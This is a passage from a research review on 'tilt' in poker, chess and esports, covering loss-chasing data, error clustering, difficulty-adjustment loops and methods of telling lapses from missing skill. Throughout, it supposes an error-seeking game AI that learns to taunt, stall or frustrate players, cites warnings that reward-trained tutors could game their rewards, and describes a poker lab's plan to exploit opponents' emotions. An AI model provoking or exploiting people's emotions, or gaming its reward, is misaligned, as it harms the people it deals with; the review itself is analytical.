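Video gamers describe something similar to chasing losses, even when they have no money at stake. *Exploring Stress in Esports Gaming* (Lee, 2021) reports that many players on a losing streak tell themselves, "Just one victory and I'm done." Losing a match can lower a player's rank, which may give them something to win back. If chess ratings have the same effect, some chess players on tilt would also keep playing.

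Lee also recorded the heart rates of 119 people aged 14 to 25 as they played League of Legends, a team battle game. Their heart rates rose more during stressful events that involved an enemy or the players themselves, and fell more slowly after events that involved their team or a teammate. The rises were larger in matches that the player won, so a raised heart rate alone is not a sign of tilt.

Wu, Lee and Steinkuehler also discuss teammates in their 2021 study of young League of Legends players. NASEF, a North American federation for school esports, draws on this study to suggest that better team communication could ease students' frustration with teammates. It also recommends teaching students to respond more productively to their own performance.

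In *The Psychology of Tilt* (Cregan, Toth and Campbell, 2025), gamers described tilt as a mixture of negative emotions, bad behaviour, impaired thinking and poor play. Because poor play is part of their definition, asking them about tilt tends to miss the times when someone got angry and played better. Experiments are more likely to catch these cases. In one, people placed more sliders after trash talk. Players' accounts of tilt therefore cannot show how often an error-seeking opponent would get more errors by upsetting someone.

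### Which triggers an opponent can control

Poker players and video gamers name different triggers for tilt, partly because poker players can have bad luck with the cards, while players of team games have to deal with teammates. *Tilt*, a research review by Henriks and Hansen (2021), cites Himmelstein, Liu and Shapiro (2017), who define tilt in video games as an inability to cope with harassment or other negative behaviour. This definition focuses on other people's conduct.

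| Trigger | Source | Who or what controls it |
|---|---|---|
| An unlucky card beats a strong hand | Palomäki | Chance |
| A long losing streak | Palomäki | Chance and the opponent's strength |
| Losing to someone who seems to play badly | Palomäki | Chance, and the opponent if it hides its strength |
| The player's own mistakes | Palomäki | The player, but the opponent can set harder problems |
| Tiredness | Palomäki | The player, but the opponent can prolong the game |
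| Taunts, or "needling" | Palomäki | The opponent or others at the table |
| Harassment | Henriks and Hansen | The opponent or teammates |
| Frustration with teammates | NASEF | Mostly the teammates |

A poker program can't arrange a bad beat, because it doesn't control the cards, but it can choose how aggressively to bet. One of the eleven statements on the Finnish sensitivity scale is that losing to aggressive opponents is like poison to the player's concentration. The scale's link with tilt is based on the total for all eleven statements, so it is not evidence about aggressive opponents in particular.

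A silent chess program could play slowly or drag out a lost game, but Palomäki lists neither tactic as a trigger. They might still work by tiring the player or annoying someone who wants to finish.

A trigger does not always lead to tilt. Henriks and Hansen describe three phases set out by Browne, who studied poker players in 1989. The player first faces a situation that could cause tilt, then struggles to stay in control, and plays worse only if that struggle fails. An opponent can therefore start this process by taunting a player, but cannot ensure that the player will tilt.

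Players' reports are also weak evidence of what an opponent intended. According to Laakasuo, people on tilt curse their opponents, but an opponent who wins with a lucky card may have done nothing to provoke them. *Emotion Regulation in eSports Gaming* comes closer to showing intent, because the League of Legends players in that study used strategies to manage their opponents' emotions as well as their own and their teammates'. For a trained program, the equivalent question is whether it would still stall or taunt if the player's mood had no effect on their errors, and the player has no way to tell.

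## What records of real play show after losses

Poker sites and chess servers log every game, so researchers can see what people do after a loss without relying on players' memories. In these records, some people play differently after losing, but the average effect on their results is small or undetectable. The records rarely show why their play changed.

### Looser poker after a big loss

In *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009) found that experienced players typically change their style after winning or losing a big pot, most notably by playing less cautiously after a big loss, apparently hoping for lucky cards that will erase it. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's break-even hypothesis, in which people who are behind accept risks for a chance to get back to where they started. It also resembles the chasing that Finnish players described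 to Palomäki and his colleagues.

The Irrelevant Investor, an investing blog, quotes a similar result from a book by Allison Schrager. In more than 500,000 online hands, about two-thirds of players were looser after a loss than after a win, meaning they were more willing to bet to stay in a hand. The blog does not name the study, which may be the same one. The comparison does not show whether losing made people looser or winning made them more careful.

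Less cautious play is not necessarily worse. If a weak player has just won a large pot and stays at the table, they have more chips to lose, so the others may be right to play more hands against them. Opponents may also start to treat the loser differently, which changes the loser's best strategy. To count errors, a researcher would have to compare each decision with the best one available at that table.

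### When chasing costs skilled players money

*Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping* (Lambrecht, 2023) avoids much of this problem by counting wins in two-player tournaments. The records cover matches on PokerStars between November 2016 and February 2017. Two players each paid $3.50 or $60 and played until one had all the chips. A player who left early forfeited their remaining chips. A sound change of style would not lower a player's win rate, and the next match was against a new opponent, who would not have seen the earlier losses.

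Lambrecht studied the most active 1% of players in each of three formats. He counted matches less than an hour apart as one session. For each player, he tested whether they ended sessions more often when ahead or behind for the session, and he classified only those whose pattern was significant at the 1% level.

| Format | Players | More likely to stop when ahead | More likely to stop when behind | No clear pattern |
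|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed, $3.50 | 148 | 18.2% | 11.5% | 70.3% |
| Fast, $3.50 | 383 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 81.2% |
| Fast, $60 | 92 | 13.0% | 1.1% | 85.9% |

To measure skill, he used a version of the Elo ratings familiar from chess. A player's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400)).

After each match the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. Lambrecht chose the size of these changes that best predicted the results. Luck decides most matches. A player one standard deviation better than their opponent wins 53.6% of the time at standard speed and only 50.8% in the fast games.

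More skilled players were more likely to be the type who stop when ahead and play on when behind. These players won more often than others overall, but their win rate fell when they started a match behind for the session. Lambrecht estimates that a typical player of this type in the fast $3.50 games wins 52.0% of matches when behind and 52.8% otherwise. If the site keeps 2% of the prize money, that difference cuts the average profit from about 12 cents a match to 7. Lambrecht puts the fall in expected profit at roughly 30% to 50%.

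Players with no clear stopping pattern won about as often when behind as at other times. The decline is therefore associated with a habit of chasing losses, and the study does not show that skilled players in general play worse when behind. The result is also fragile, because it is significant only at the 5% level and loses significance if a session is defined as ending after a two-hour break instead of a one-hour break. Lambrecht suggests that a break of between one and two hours may be enough for players to reset mentally.

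Players who chase played about twice as many matches as similarly skilled players with no clear pattern. They also showed no detectable delay in returning after a losing session, while other players took longer to come back.

### Losing streaks in chess and League of Legends

In online chess, a loss seems to have little effect on the average player's next result. In *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis*, Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025) studied the game histories of players in three rating bands on Lichess and of 25 grandmasters. The lowest band, rated 1700 to 1900, included 36 players and more than 590,000 one-minute games. Their model estimated each player's chance of winning from their usual results, their colour, the difference in ratings and the result of the previous game.

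The estimated average effect of the previous result was close to zero in every group, including when the researchers used the last ten results instead and when they looked at three-minute games. For individual players in the lowest band and among the grandmasters, the estimated effect of a win on the chance of winning the next game ranged from −10 to +12 percentage points, and most estimates were compatible with no effect. The lowest estimate among the grandmasters was for an account of the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who the researchers suggest may not take such games seriously.

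The model compares games after a loss with games after a win, so it could miss some tilt. If losing made people reckless and winning made them careless to the same degree, the two effects would cancel out. The model also uses only results, so it can miss extra errors made by a player who still wins.

*Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In 123 million Lichess games between nearly a million players, both winning and losing streaks were longer than they would be if each player's results came in random order. Losing streaks were typically longer than winning streaks.

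But a player can have longer losing streaks than chance predicts even if no loss affects the next game. For example, a player might win 60% of games after sleeping well and 40% after sleeping badly, with equally many days of each kind. Five games in a row on the same day would all be losses 4.4% of the time. Shuffling the games across days, to show what chance predicts, lowers the figure to about 3.1%.

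*Streaks and Coping* (Deng, Trepanowski and colleagues, 2024) examined 597,680 matches from top players of League of Legends, a team game. Losing streaks were associated with slightly worse performance. Players on a losing streak tended to switch to a different character or position, but players who kept the same ones did better overall.

Switching could therefore explain part of the decline. *When to Switch, Not Just What* (2026), a study of the card-battle game Clash Royale, uses the term "mastery loss" for the temporary drop in performance while a player learns a new strategy. A player might switch in anger and then make skill-revealing errors that anyone new to the strategy would make. The study also defines "tilt-like reactivity" by abrupt switching and other erratic behaviour after losses. It does not measure emotion, so a calm player who was experimenting could fit the definition.

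### Errors that follow errors within a chess game

A chess engine can show whether individual moves get worse after a setback. Adhikari, Anatolyev and Dagaev, in *Do Mistakes Provoke New Mistakes?*, analysed 64,404 moves from 885 games at an elite tournament in the Netherlands between 2011 and 2020. They used Stockfish to grade each move, with errors ranging from inaccuracies that worsened the player's position by less than half a pawn to blunders that worsened it by two pawns or more. They estimated how a player's last five moves affected their tendency to err on the next one.

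An inaccuracy on the previous move raised this tendency by 0.20, on a scale where unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 1. An inaccuracy five moves earlier raised it by only 0.06. Blunders lowered it in both cases, and the researchers concluded that blunders tend to make players more disciplined.

Their full model does not support that conclusion, because it also adds 0.562 for each pawn of average loss over the last five moves and 0.143 for each pawn lost on the worst of them. If a player's only mistake in those five moves was a 2.5-pawn blunder two moves ago, the blunder itself contributes −0.41, but it also raises the average loss by half a pawn and sets the worst loss at 2.5 pawns, which together contribute about +0.64. The model therefore predicts more errors after this blunder than after five perfect moves.

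*Errors in Chess Impair Subsequent Performance of Novices, But Not Experts* is a much larger study, covering over a million online games by weaker and stronger players. After an error, players slowed down and their accuracy fell by roughly 20%. The decline was smaller among experts, and it persisted when players took more than ten seconds over the next move. This slowing differs from the fast clicking that poker players associate with tilt and from the haste after lost gambles in the laboratory.

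Errors may cluster for reasons other than emotion. A position hard enough to cause one mistake is often still hard a move later. Adhikari and colleagues adjusted for the players' ratings, the engine's score and the number of pieces gone from the board, but not for how hard the best move was to find. They also acknowledge that players in worse positions may deliberately seek complications.

### Who keeps playing, and for how long

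Games played soon after a loss come only from people who chose to continue. Avoyan, Khubulashvili and Mekerishvili (2025) found two types of online chess players, those more likely to stop after a loss and those more likely to stop after a win. If the players who kept going after losses were weaker, games after a loss would have worse results even if losing didn't affect how anyone played.

Both Gee and colleagues and Lambrecht reduce this problem by allowing for each player's usual win rate. They cannot remove it entirely, because a player may stop on the evenings when they are most upset, and the games they would have played worst are then missing. The chess model also counts the next game a player starts even if it comes days later, when they may have calmed down. But about 85% of one-minute games in the 1700–1900 group began within five minutes of the previous one, so most of the data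 come from continuous play.

Players' choice of when to stop can also distort comparisons between early and late games. Agarwal, Burghardt and Lerman (2017), in *On Quitting*, found that players of a casual online game were more likely to end a session after an especially large improvement, so their last score tended to be their best. A researcher who compared first and last games could mistake this for steady improvement during the session.

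Fatigue could also explain worse play after losses, since a person on a long losing streak has been playing for a while. *The Influence of Social Ties on Performance in Team-based Online Games* (2018) found that people who played only with friends got worse over a session. In sessions of three matches, their average score for kills, deaths and assists fell from above 3.3 in the first match to below 3.2 in the last. People who played only with strangers showed no such clear decline, although tiredness should affect them too. In the poker tournaments, Lambrecht adjusted for the number of matches already played in the session, and the drop among players who chase remained.

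Deng and colleagues found that League of Legends players took longer breaks after both winning and losing streaks, but these breaks were associated with slightly better performance only after losses. If breaks helped only by relieving tiredness, they should also have helped after wins. This suggests a reaction to losing, but the evidence is weak because players chose when to take breaks.

Adaptive opponents are less of a concern in the studies that compare separate games. Lichess pairs players with whoever of similar rating is available, and Lambrecht's players faced a new opponent in each match. Within a single chess game, though, the opponent has seen the mistake and can press the advantage, so stronger pressure may cause some of the later errors.

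### Small averages and severe episodes

These small effects can be consistent with players' stories of losing months of winnings in an evening. In the fast $3.50 games, players who chase won about 0.8 percentage points less often when behind. They may have always played slightly worse when behind, or they may have played normally in 19 matches out of 20 and been on severe tilt in the other, with their chance of winning it down by about 15 points. The average would be about the same in both cases, and people asked about tilt would naturally recall the match with severe tilt.

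Neither the stories nor the records show that an opponent caused the change on purpose. In the tournaments, the person who profits from a player chasing losses is usually not the one who beat them earlier, and both opponents may just have been trying to win. But in an earlier version of the chess study, Avoyan and Khubulashvili describe players who respond to failure by continuing until they win, so an opponent could keep some people playing just by beating them.

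A better test for deliberate provocation would look for opponents who give something up to upset a player. Chess servers record how long each move takes, so researchers could find players who stall in positions they are already winning and check whether their opponents make more errors in an immediate rematch. They would also need to rule out that the players who stalled were just distracted.

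## Game systems that track or steer a player's frustration

Many video games use dynamic difficulty adjustment, which automatically changes the difficulty during play in response to how the player is doing. Designers usually use it to keep people from getting bored or giving up. An error-seeking opponent could use the same measurements and controls to upset people, although no game system seems to have learned to do so.

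### Measure, compare, adjust

*AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026), a review of games used for training, describes dynamic difficulty adjustment as a control loop. The system measures a signal such as the player's success rate, compares it with a target, changes the game to narrow the gap, and measures again.

Teaching programs of the 1970s and 1980s used simple versions of this loop. In the review's example, the program slows its presentation by 20% whenever a pupil's accuracy drops below 70%. A pupil who got 60% right at ten questions a minute would then see eight a minute. If the pupil got 65% right at that speed, the rate would fall to 6.4, and it would stay there once accuracy reached 70%.

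Game developers later made the adjustments continuous. Hunicke published *The Case for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* in 2005. Tripathi and Kapralos write that the "AI Director" in the zombie shooter Left 4 Dead adjusts the number of enemies and the difficulty according to signals of the player's stress. They do not specify the signals, which could be game events, such as injuries to the player's character, rather than measurements of emotion.

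Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Asking*, describe a loop in enough detail to follow one adjustment. In their game the player flies a ship through enemy fire. A language model drafts a level to suit a particular player, and a separate procedure then checks how hard the draft is and corrects it. The measure of difficulty is

1 / (1 + exp(−S)),

where S is the sum, over several features of the level, of

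weight × ln(feature in this level / same feature in a standard level).

The standard level therefore scores 0.5. The features with the largest weights are the share of enemies that aim at the ship (0.25) and the number of bullets per second (0.20). Doubling the bullets alone would raise the score to about 0.535.

The procedure measures each level by having the same computer-controlled player, or bot, play it. The bot's reading on the standard level is 0.573, but the formula should give 0.5, so the procedure adds 0.073 to every target. It accepts a level once the reading is within 0.06 of the target.

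Suppose a player's profile calls for a difficulty of 0.40, which makes the target 0.473. The readings here are invented. The bot plays the draft and the reading is 0.25. The draft is too easy by 0.223, so the procedure increases enemy fire. The next reading is 0.27. Lu and colleagues found that more fire and more waves of enemies could not raise difficulty much beyond this point, because weak enemies leave the screen quickly and seldom threaten the ship. The procedure therefore replaces some of them, starting at the end of the level, with stronger enemies that aim at the ship, stay longer and take more hits to destroy. The third reading is 0.45, which is close enough to the target for the procedure to stop.

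Enemy fire is a poor control because, under the formula, going from 0.25 to 0.473 by adding bullets alone would take about 140 times as many. Across the levels Lu and colleagues tested, the whole procedure cut the average gap from 0.204 to 0.011, usually within two or three plays.

This loop finishes before the person starts the level, and it measures difficulty, not frustration. The researchers left it out of their 12-person study. Before the loop runs, a language model uses a record of one session to estimate four of the player's traits, including how well they dodge. The system then treats these estimates as fixed. If the player was on tilt during that session, the system would probably underestimate their dodging skill and give them levels that were too easy.

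### Keeping a board game close

A board-game program can adjust to a weaker opponent without modelling that person. *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) does this by changing how the program chooses its moves. An ordinary program looks ahead, assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible, and picks the move with the best resulting score, whereas Minibal chooses moves to keep the game close.

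Suppose the program has three moves, which it scores at +0.8, +0.1 and −0.05, where positive numbers favour the program. An ordinary program plays the +0.8 move. One version of Minibal plays the move closest to zero, here −0.05. Another version, Minibal+, plays the move with the smallest positive score, here +0.1, and plays a move with a negative score only if no move has a positive one.

The researchers tested all three methods in seven board games, including chess and draughts. Each method used strong evaluations of positions and faced an ordinary program that used weak ones. With 20 seconds of thinking time per move, the results were:

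| Method | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Smallest positive score (Minibal+) | 21% | 54% | 24% |
| Score closest to zero | 1% | 30% | 69% |

Minibal+ had a nearly even record against much weaker opponents. The version that aimed for zero lost most of its games, usually by a narrow margin. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect that this version chose slightly losing positions too often, which gave the opponent many chances to win.

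A trainer could use Minibal+ to find out what a pupil does not know, because in a close game each mistake still has consequences. But Minibal+ does not look for positions that a particular pupil finds hard.

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave argue that people will enjoy narrow defeats and more frequent wins, and so will keep playing. They have not tested this on people, and the research that Green and colleagues review suggests that near misses can be especially frustrating. A player who repeatedly gains a slight advantage but only ever draws might be more frustrated than one who loses quickly.

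Minibal+ can also pass up an obvious win to keep the game close, and a player who noticed might feel toyed with. The researchers suggest making the program take any win it has proved. This rule raised its average result from −3% to about +10%, on a scale where 0% is even and 100% is winning every game.

### Failing at a game and finding it hard

A game's control loop can respond only to what it measures, and a player's errors may be a poor guide to how the player feels. Researchers therefore distinguish objective difficulty, the probability that the player fails a task, from subjective difficulty, the player's own view of how they did. A game can calculate objective difficulty from play but has to ask the player about subjective difficulty.

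*Atari Games Challenge* (Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a pilot study with 19 students in Copenhagen. After a tutorial, each student played three old Atari games at three difficulty settings, in random order, for two minutes at a time. After each of the nine rounds, they rated their experience on ten questions, including how challenging the game was and how much mastery they felt. The researchers also recorded brain activity and eye movements but have not yet analysed them for signs of difficulty.

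The difficulty settings affected players differently in each game. In Boxing, students felt less mastery at harder settings and more mastery with practice. In Turmoil, a shooting game, harder settings felt more challenging, but students' scores did little to explain this. Students' comments on recordings of their play showed that they had often ignored the score and judged the difficulty by the number of enemies. In Word Zapper, which combines shooting with spelling from memory, the settings had no clear effect on any of the ratings examined. Many students had misunderstood the rules or overlooked important ones.

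Jarma Montoya and colleagues conclude that in Boxing, difficulty and practice both affected students' sense of mastery through their scores. This makes sense for practice, since scores rose by about 25% with each session and students with higher scores felt more mastery. It doesn't explain the effect of difficulty, because scores also rose by about 3% with each harder setting, which should have made students feel slightly more mastery, but they felt less. Something other than the score, such as the rival boxer's speed, must have lowered their sense of mastery.

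The study is small, and its statistical models treat the three rounds each student played as if they came from different people. The researchers also acknowledge that their questionnaire could not distinguish frustration from focused engagement, so a player struggling with a hard but absorbing fight might give the same answers as one who was fed up with it.

For an error-seeking opponent, the number of errors measures objective difficulty, but the pilot gives little reason to assume that frustration rises and falls with the error count. Students playing Word Zapper often failed because they did not understand the game, and a trainer would want to know about those errors regardless of how the students felt.

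### The same controls with a different goal

In their review, Tripathi and Kapralos criticise dynamic difficulty adjustment for optimising engagement and satisfaction rather than lasting competence. They say these systems respond within seconds but react to poor performance without identifying its cause. They argue that a good training system should distinguish lasting gaps in knowledge from passing mistakes.

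Replacing designers' rules with reinforcement learning does not solve this problem. Tripathi and Kapralos warn that a program rewarded for pupils' accuracy might repeat similar exercises until pupils remember the answers, or give so many hints that pupils cannot manage without them. One rewarded for time spent might offer easy, entertaining material. Either program would earn its reward without teaching pupils much. These examples are hypothetical, and so is an error-seeking trainer that provokes its pupil.

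Suppose a game could measure frustration on a scale from 0 to 10 and adjusted itself by this rule:

change in difficulty = 0.05 × (target frustration − measured frustration).

If the target frustration level is 3 and the player is at 7, the system lowers difficulty by 0.2. Changing the target to 9 would make it raise difficulty by 0.1 for the same player at the same moment. A system built to reduce frustration could therefore increase it with the same sensor and controls if someone changed its objective.

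Lu and colleagues used a generator to build game levels for bots of five different abilities. Four of the five bots survived levels built from their true profiles, but all five died in levels built from mismatched profiles. Each bot had one run per level, and the bots had no emotions, so the experiment shows only that the same generator can build levels that suit or overwhelm a player, depending on the profile it receives.

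Increasing frustration may be harder than reducing it. Under the rule above, a harder game is always more frustrating, but some people enjoy the added difficulty. Frustrated players may also try harder or quit, so a fixed frustration target would not help an error-seeking opponent, which might instead learn to keep people only mildly annoyed.

A frustration sensor would help an error-seeking opponent time its provocations, though the opponent would not need to measure frustration. With a sensor, it could wait until the player was already annoyed before stalling or sending a taunt. A designer could also use the sensor to correct the opponent's reward.

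In the systems described so far, people chose the goals and wrote the rules for reaching them. The developers of Left 4 Dead decided that its director should respond to stress. Lu and colleagues set the difficulty weights in advance and used data from 167 runs to work out how much enemy fire suited players of different abilities. Minibal's programs learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves, but Cohen-Solal and Cazenave wrote the rule that keeps games close. None of these systems was rewarded for upsetting a player, so they do not show whether a program would discover how to do so.

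### A plan to profit from tilt

*Computer Poker Research at LIACC* (Teófilo, Reis and colleagues, 2013) describes plans for poker programs at the University of Porto's artificial intelligence laboratory. One planned component, the "Emotion Analyzer", would give a program an advantage by exploiting weaknesses linked to human opponents' emotional state. Another would let the programs play people for real money.

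The planned program would detect when a person might be on tilt and exploit it. Teófilo and colleagues note that big wins can also make players overconfident and careless. They do not specify which signs the program would look for. An earlier program from the laboratory tracked how often opponents paid to see the first shared cards and how often they raised rather than called. It used these measures to adapt its play and beat all eight of the simple programs it faced. The same measures might also reveal tilt, for example if someone suddenly started paying to see far more hands after a large loss.

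An invented example shows how a poker program could profit from an opponent's tilt. The program bets 100 chips into a pot of 100. When calm, the opponent folds 55% of the time, so a bluff wins 100 chips 55% of the time and loses 100 the rest of the time, for an average gain of 10. On tilt, the opponent folds only 35% of the time, and the same bluff loses an average of 30 chips. The program should then stop bluffing and bet its strong hands. A strong hand that always wins when called gains an average of 145 chips against the calm opponent and 165 against the tilted one.

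The plan covers detecting tilt but not causing it. However, a program that can profit from tilt may also have a reason to provoke it. If provoking the opponent cost 30 chips, the program would win back more than that with two strong hands against the tilted opponent.

Teófilo and colleagues planned to test the method first on programs that simulated emotions and then on people. The tests on people are essential because a detector that works well on simulated tilt could fail on real tilt. These tests were also meant to show whether the simulated emotions were realistic.

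There is no sign that the researchers published such a test. The publication list on LIACC's *Luís Filipe Guimarães Teófilo* page runs to 2015 and has no title that mentions tilt or emotion. But the list is incomplete, and a test of tilt detection could appear in a paper on another subject or in Teófilo's doctoral thesis, which the computer-science bibliography dblp lists as *Methodologies and Tools for Creating Competitive Poker Playing Agents* (2016).

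*The science and detection of tilting* also argues for developing an automatic tilt detector, and suggests looking for tilt in players' facial expressions. A poker site could use a detector to suggest a break to a player who was losing control, but an opponent with access to the same camera could use one to decide when to raise the stakes.

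## Telling missing skill from lost composure in play data

Upset players also make mistakes they would have made anyway, so a coach reading a trainer's record of errors has to estimate how likely the player would have been to make each one when calm. The coach can compare the errors with a prediction, test the player again later, model what the player knows, or look for direct signs of emotion.

### Predicting errors from the position, rating and clock

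*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, by Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, is the basis for prediction. It measures how a chess player's chance of a blunder depends on the position, the player's rating and the time left. The researchers used about 200 million amateur games from an online server and about a million tournament games between top players. They took every position with at most six pieces, where a tablebase shows which moves give up a win or a draw, and left out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse. This gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

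Their main measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Someone who moved at random would blunder at exactly this rate. People do much better, and a simple formula, related to the quantal response model from the robot security game, fits their results quite well:

chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

Here β is the blunder potential, and c is how many times more likely the player is to pick a given sound move than a given blunder. The best fit for c is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If 8 of 10 legal moves are blunders, the formula gives an amateur a 21% chance of blundering and a top player a 4% chance.

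The blunder rate depended more on the position than on the player's rating. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than amateurs rated 1800 did in positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher. In games with three minutes per player, the time remaining hardly affected the blunder rate until a player had about ten seconds left, when the rate rose steeply.

The researchers also tried to predict individual blunders in a set of decisions where half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Features of the position alone gave 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left. Adding ratings and time to the position did not improve accuracy. When they held the exact position fixed, for 25 common positions, ratings and time together gave 63% accuracy, so more than a third of these predictions were still wrong.

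In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The researchers considered whether the stronger players were blundering on purpose for some later advantage, but in their examples the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they had nothing to gain by blundering. An evaluator who assumed that higher-rated players always make fewer errors would expect too few from a strong player in such a position, and might mistake the extra errors for tilt.

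### How large an excess has to be

Adding up the predicted chances of error over many decisions gives the number of errors to expect from a settled player. A sustained excess suggests that the player's state has changed. In the earlier invented example, a settled player has a 10% chance of an error at each of the last 35 decisions, or 3.5 expected errors, so seven errors would be twice the expected number.

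Seven errors is twice the prediction, but a settled player would make at least that many in about 5.5% of games by luck alone. A player on tilt, with an 18% chance of an error at each decision, would reach seven in only about 45% of games, so an evaluator who suspected tilt at seven or more errors would miss more than half of the tilted games. If the player is on tilt in one game out of ten, slightly more than half of the evaluator's suspicions would be wrong.

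Ten games are much more informative than one. Over ten games, a settled player would make about 35 errors and a player on tilt about 63, while luck typically shifts the settled player's total by only five or six. But a long window can hide a short episode of tilt. Gee and colleagues treat one-minute chess games as a single session if each starts within five minutes of the start of the previous one, and 26% of the grandmasters' sessions contained more than ten games. A few reckless moves would hardly change the error total for such a session.

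Even an evaluator who was sure that a player was on tilt could rarely tell whether a particular error came from lost composure or missing skill. If tilt raises the chance of an error from 10% to 18% and never prevents one, it causes (18 − 10) / 18, or 44%, of the errors made on tilt, but the records don't show which ones. Errors in easy positions are the clearest evidence of lost composure. If tilt raises the chance of an error from 1% to 9%, it causes about 89% of the errors, but if it raises the chance from 50% to 58%, it causes only 14%. To estimate these rates, the evaluator would need many similar decisions by the same player, some made while upset and some while calm.

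### What to include in the prediction

A model that ignores the clock can make hurried players look upset. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained a learner model with and without clock information and tested both versions on positions where the player had less than 5% of their starting time left. People blundered in 11.6% of these positions, the version with the clock in 11.4%, and the version without it in 9.5%. Over a thousand such moves, an evaluator using the version without the clock would find about 21 more blunders than it predicted and might blame emotion for them.

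When the researchers gave the first version the same boards with a false clock reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. Time pressure also affects elite players. According to *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, 18 of 20 had a higher blunder score in blitz games than at the standard speed, and the average nearly doubled. Some predictors are no use here because their training data excludes hurried play. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents the latest version of Maia, discards every position after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds.

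Adding the player's recent behaviour improves predictions of their next move but can hide tilt. *Otter* uses the last 20 moves, and Dziwniel and Lu's model uses the time spent on each of the last eight. If people who have just played several quick, poor moves tend to play another, such a model may learn to predict it. The player's blunders would then match the prediction rather than exceed it. For diagnosis, the prediction should describe the same player in a settled state, so its inputs should leave out anything that tilt changes.

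*Otter* also underpredicts blunders, because its training favours the most common move and blunders are rare, so even a calm player would seem to make too many. The evaluator can correct for this by comparing the player with games they played while calm. This also accounts for personal weaknesses. For example, a player rated 1500 who has never studied rook endings will make more errors in them than other players of that rating, even when calm.

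Positions where the expected move depends on a player's rating can help tell missing skill from a lapse. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the engine's best move at higher ones, without ever switching back. A lapse becomes a more plausible explanation for that blunder if the player is rated well above the switch, while missing skill is likelier if the player is rated below it. But the switch comes from a model's predictions, so an evaluator would have to check it against real players' moves.

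### Testing the player again

A more direct test is to present the same problem again when the player has settled. *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Newman and Clements used this approach with schoolchildren's written mathematics in the 1970s and 1980s. They gave the same questions more than once and counted an error as careless if the child answered that question correctly on another occasion.

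A correct answer on a retest can make missing skill look like lost composure, because the child may not have known the answer the first time. They may have learned from the first error, studied the topic since, or remembered the answer without understanding it. They may also have been lucky. A child who gets an ending wrong three times in ten when settled will pass a single retest 70% of the time, whatever caused the original error.

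Changing the appearance of the problem makes it harder to rely on memory. In chess endings without castling, the evaluator can reflect the board from left to right, turn it upside down and swap the colours, or do both. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* treats the original position and these three variants as equivalent, because the rules make them equally hard. A reflection changes how the position looks but not the method it calls for, so a pupil who has learned that method will still recognise where it applies.

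To allow for learning, the evaluator can also retest errors that the pupil made while settled. Suppose that a month later the pupil solves 40% of those positions, thanks to learning, memory and luck, but 65% of the positions they got wrong while upset, and 90% of positions they already knew how to solve. Then about half of the errors made while upset were caused by emotion, since half of 90% plus half of 40% is 65%. This calculation assumes that the pupil learns equally from both kinds of error, but someone who went over a painful loss for days might learn more from it.

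### Slips in Bayesian knowledge tracing

Teaching programs often have to judge what a pupil knows without repeating a question. Many use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and J. R. Anderson introduced in the 1990s. For each skill, the program keeps an estimate P of the probability that the pupil knows it. It allows for a slip, a wrong answer despite knowing the skill, with probability s, and for a lucky guess with probability g. After a wrong answer, the probability that the pupil knew the skill becomes

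P(known | wrong) = P × s / (P × s + (1 − P) × (1 − g)).

For a correct answer, 1 − s replaces s and g replaces 1 − g. The program then allows for learning. If t is the probability that a pupil who lacked the skill has just acquired it, the new estimate is

next P = P(known | answer) + (1 − P(known | answer)) × t.

For example, a pupil with P = 0.8, s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1 probably knows the skill. The probability that the pupil knows the skill but slips is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that the pupil lacks the skill and answers wrongly is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A wrong answer therefore has a 0.08 / 0.24, or one in three, chance of being a slip. After a wrong answer, and allowing for learning, the estimated probability that the pupil knows the skill falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

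In this basic version, s is the same for every answer, so it cannot rise when a pupil gets upset. In 2008, Baker, Corbett and Aleven published a version that estimates slips from context. According to Zhang and colleagues, it uses the pupil's next two answers on the same skill. In the example, two correct answers would raise the chance that the error was a slip from 33% to about 76%, while two wrong ones would lower it to about 1%.

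This makes tilt hard to detect. A pupil who is upset for several minutes may get all three questions wrong despite knowing the skill, and the model will then put the probability that they have it close to zero. The model works best for isolated lapses, but many of those are part of how the player performs in their settled state, so they count as skill-revealing errors under the settled-state test. To find errors caused by emotion, an evaluator would have to check whether slips became more common when the player was upset.

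Studies of carelessness and emotion are also hard to interpret, because pupils' knowledge can affect both. San Pedro, Rodrigo and Baker found that pupils with more slips by this measure were less confused and more engaged, and a later study found no significant link with frustration. Zhang and colleagues applied the contextual slip model to 4,880 errors in a game about decimals. Pupils whose errors looked more like slips were much less often confused or frustrated (r = −0.87). Pupils who know more are probably less frustrated, and the model is more likely to call their errors slips, so the correlation does not show that frustration makes pupils careful.

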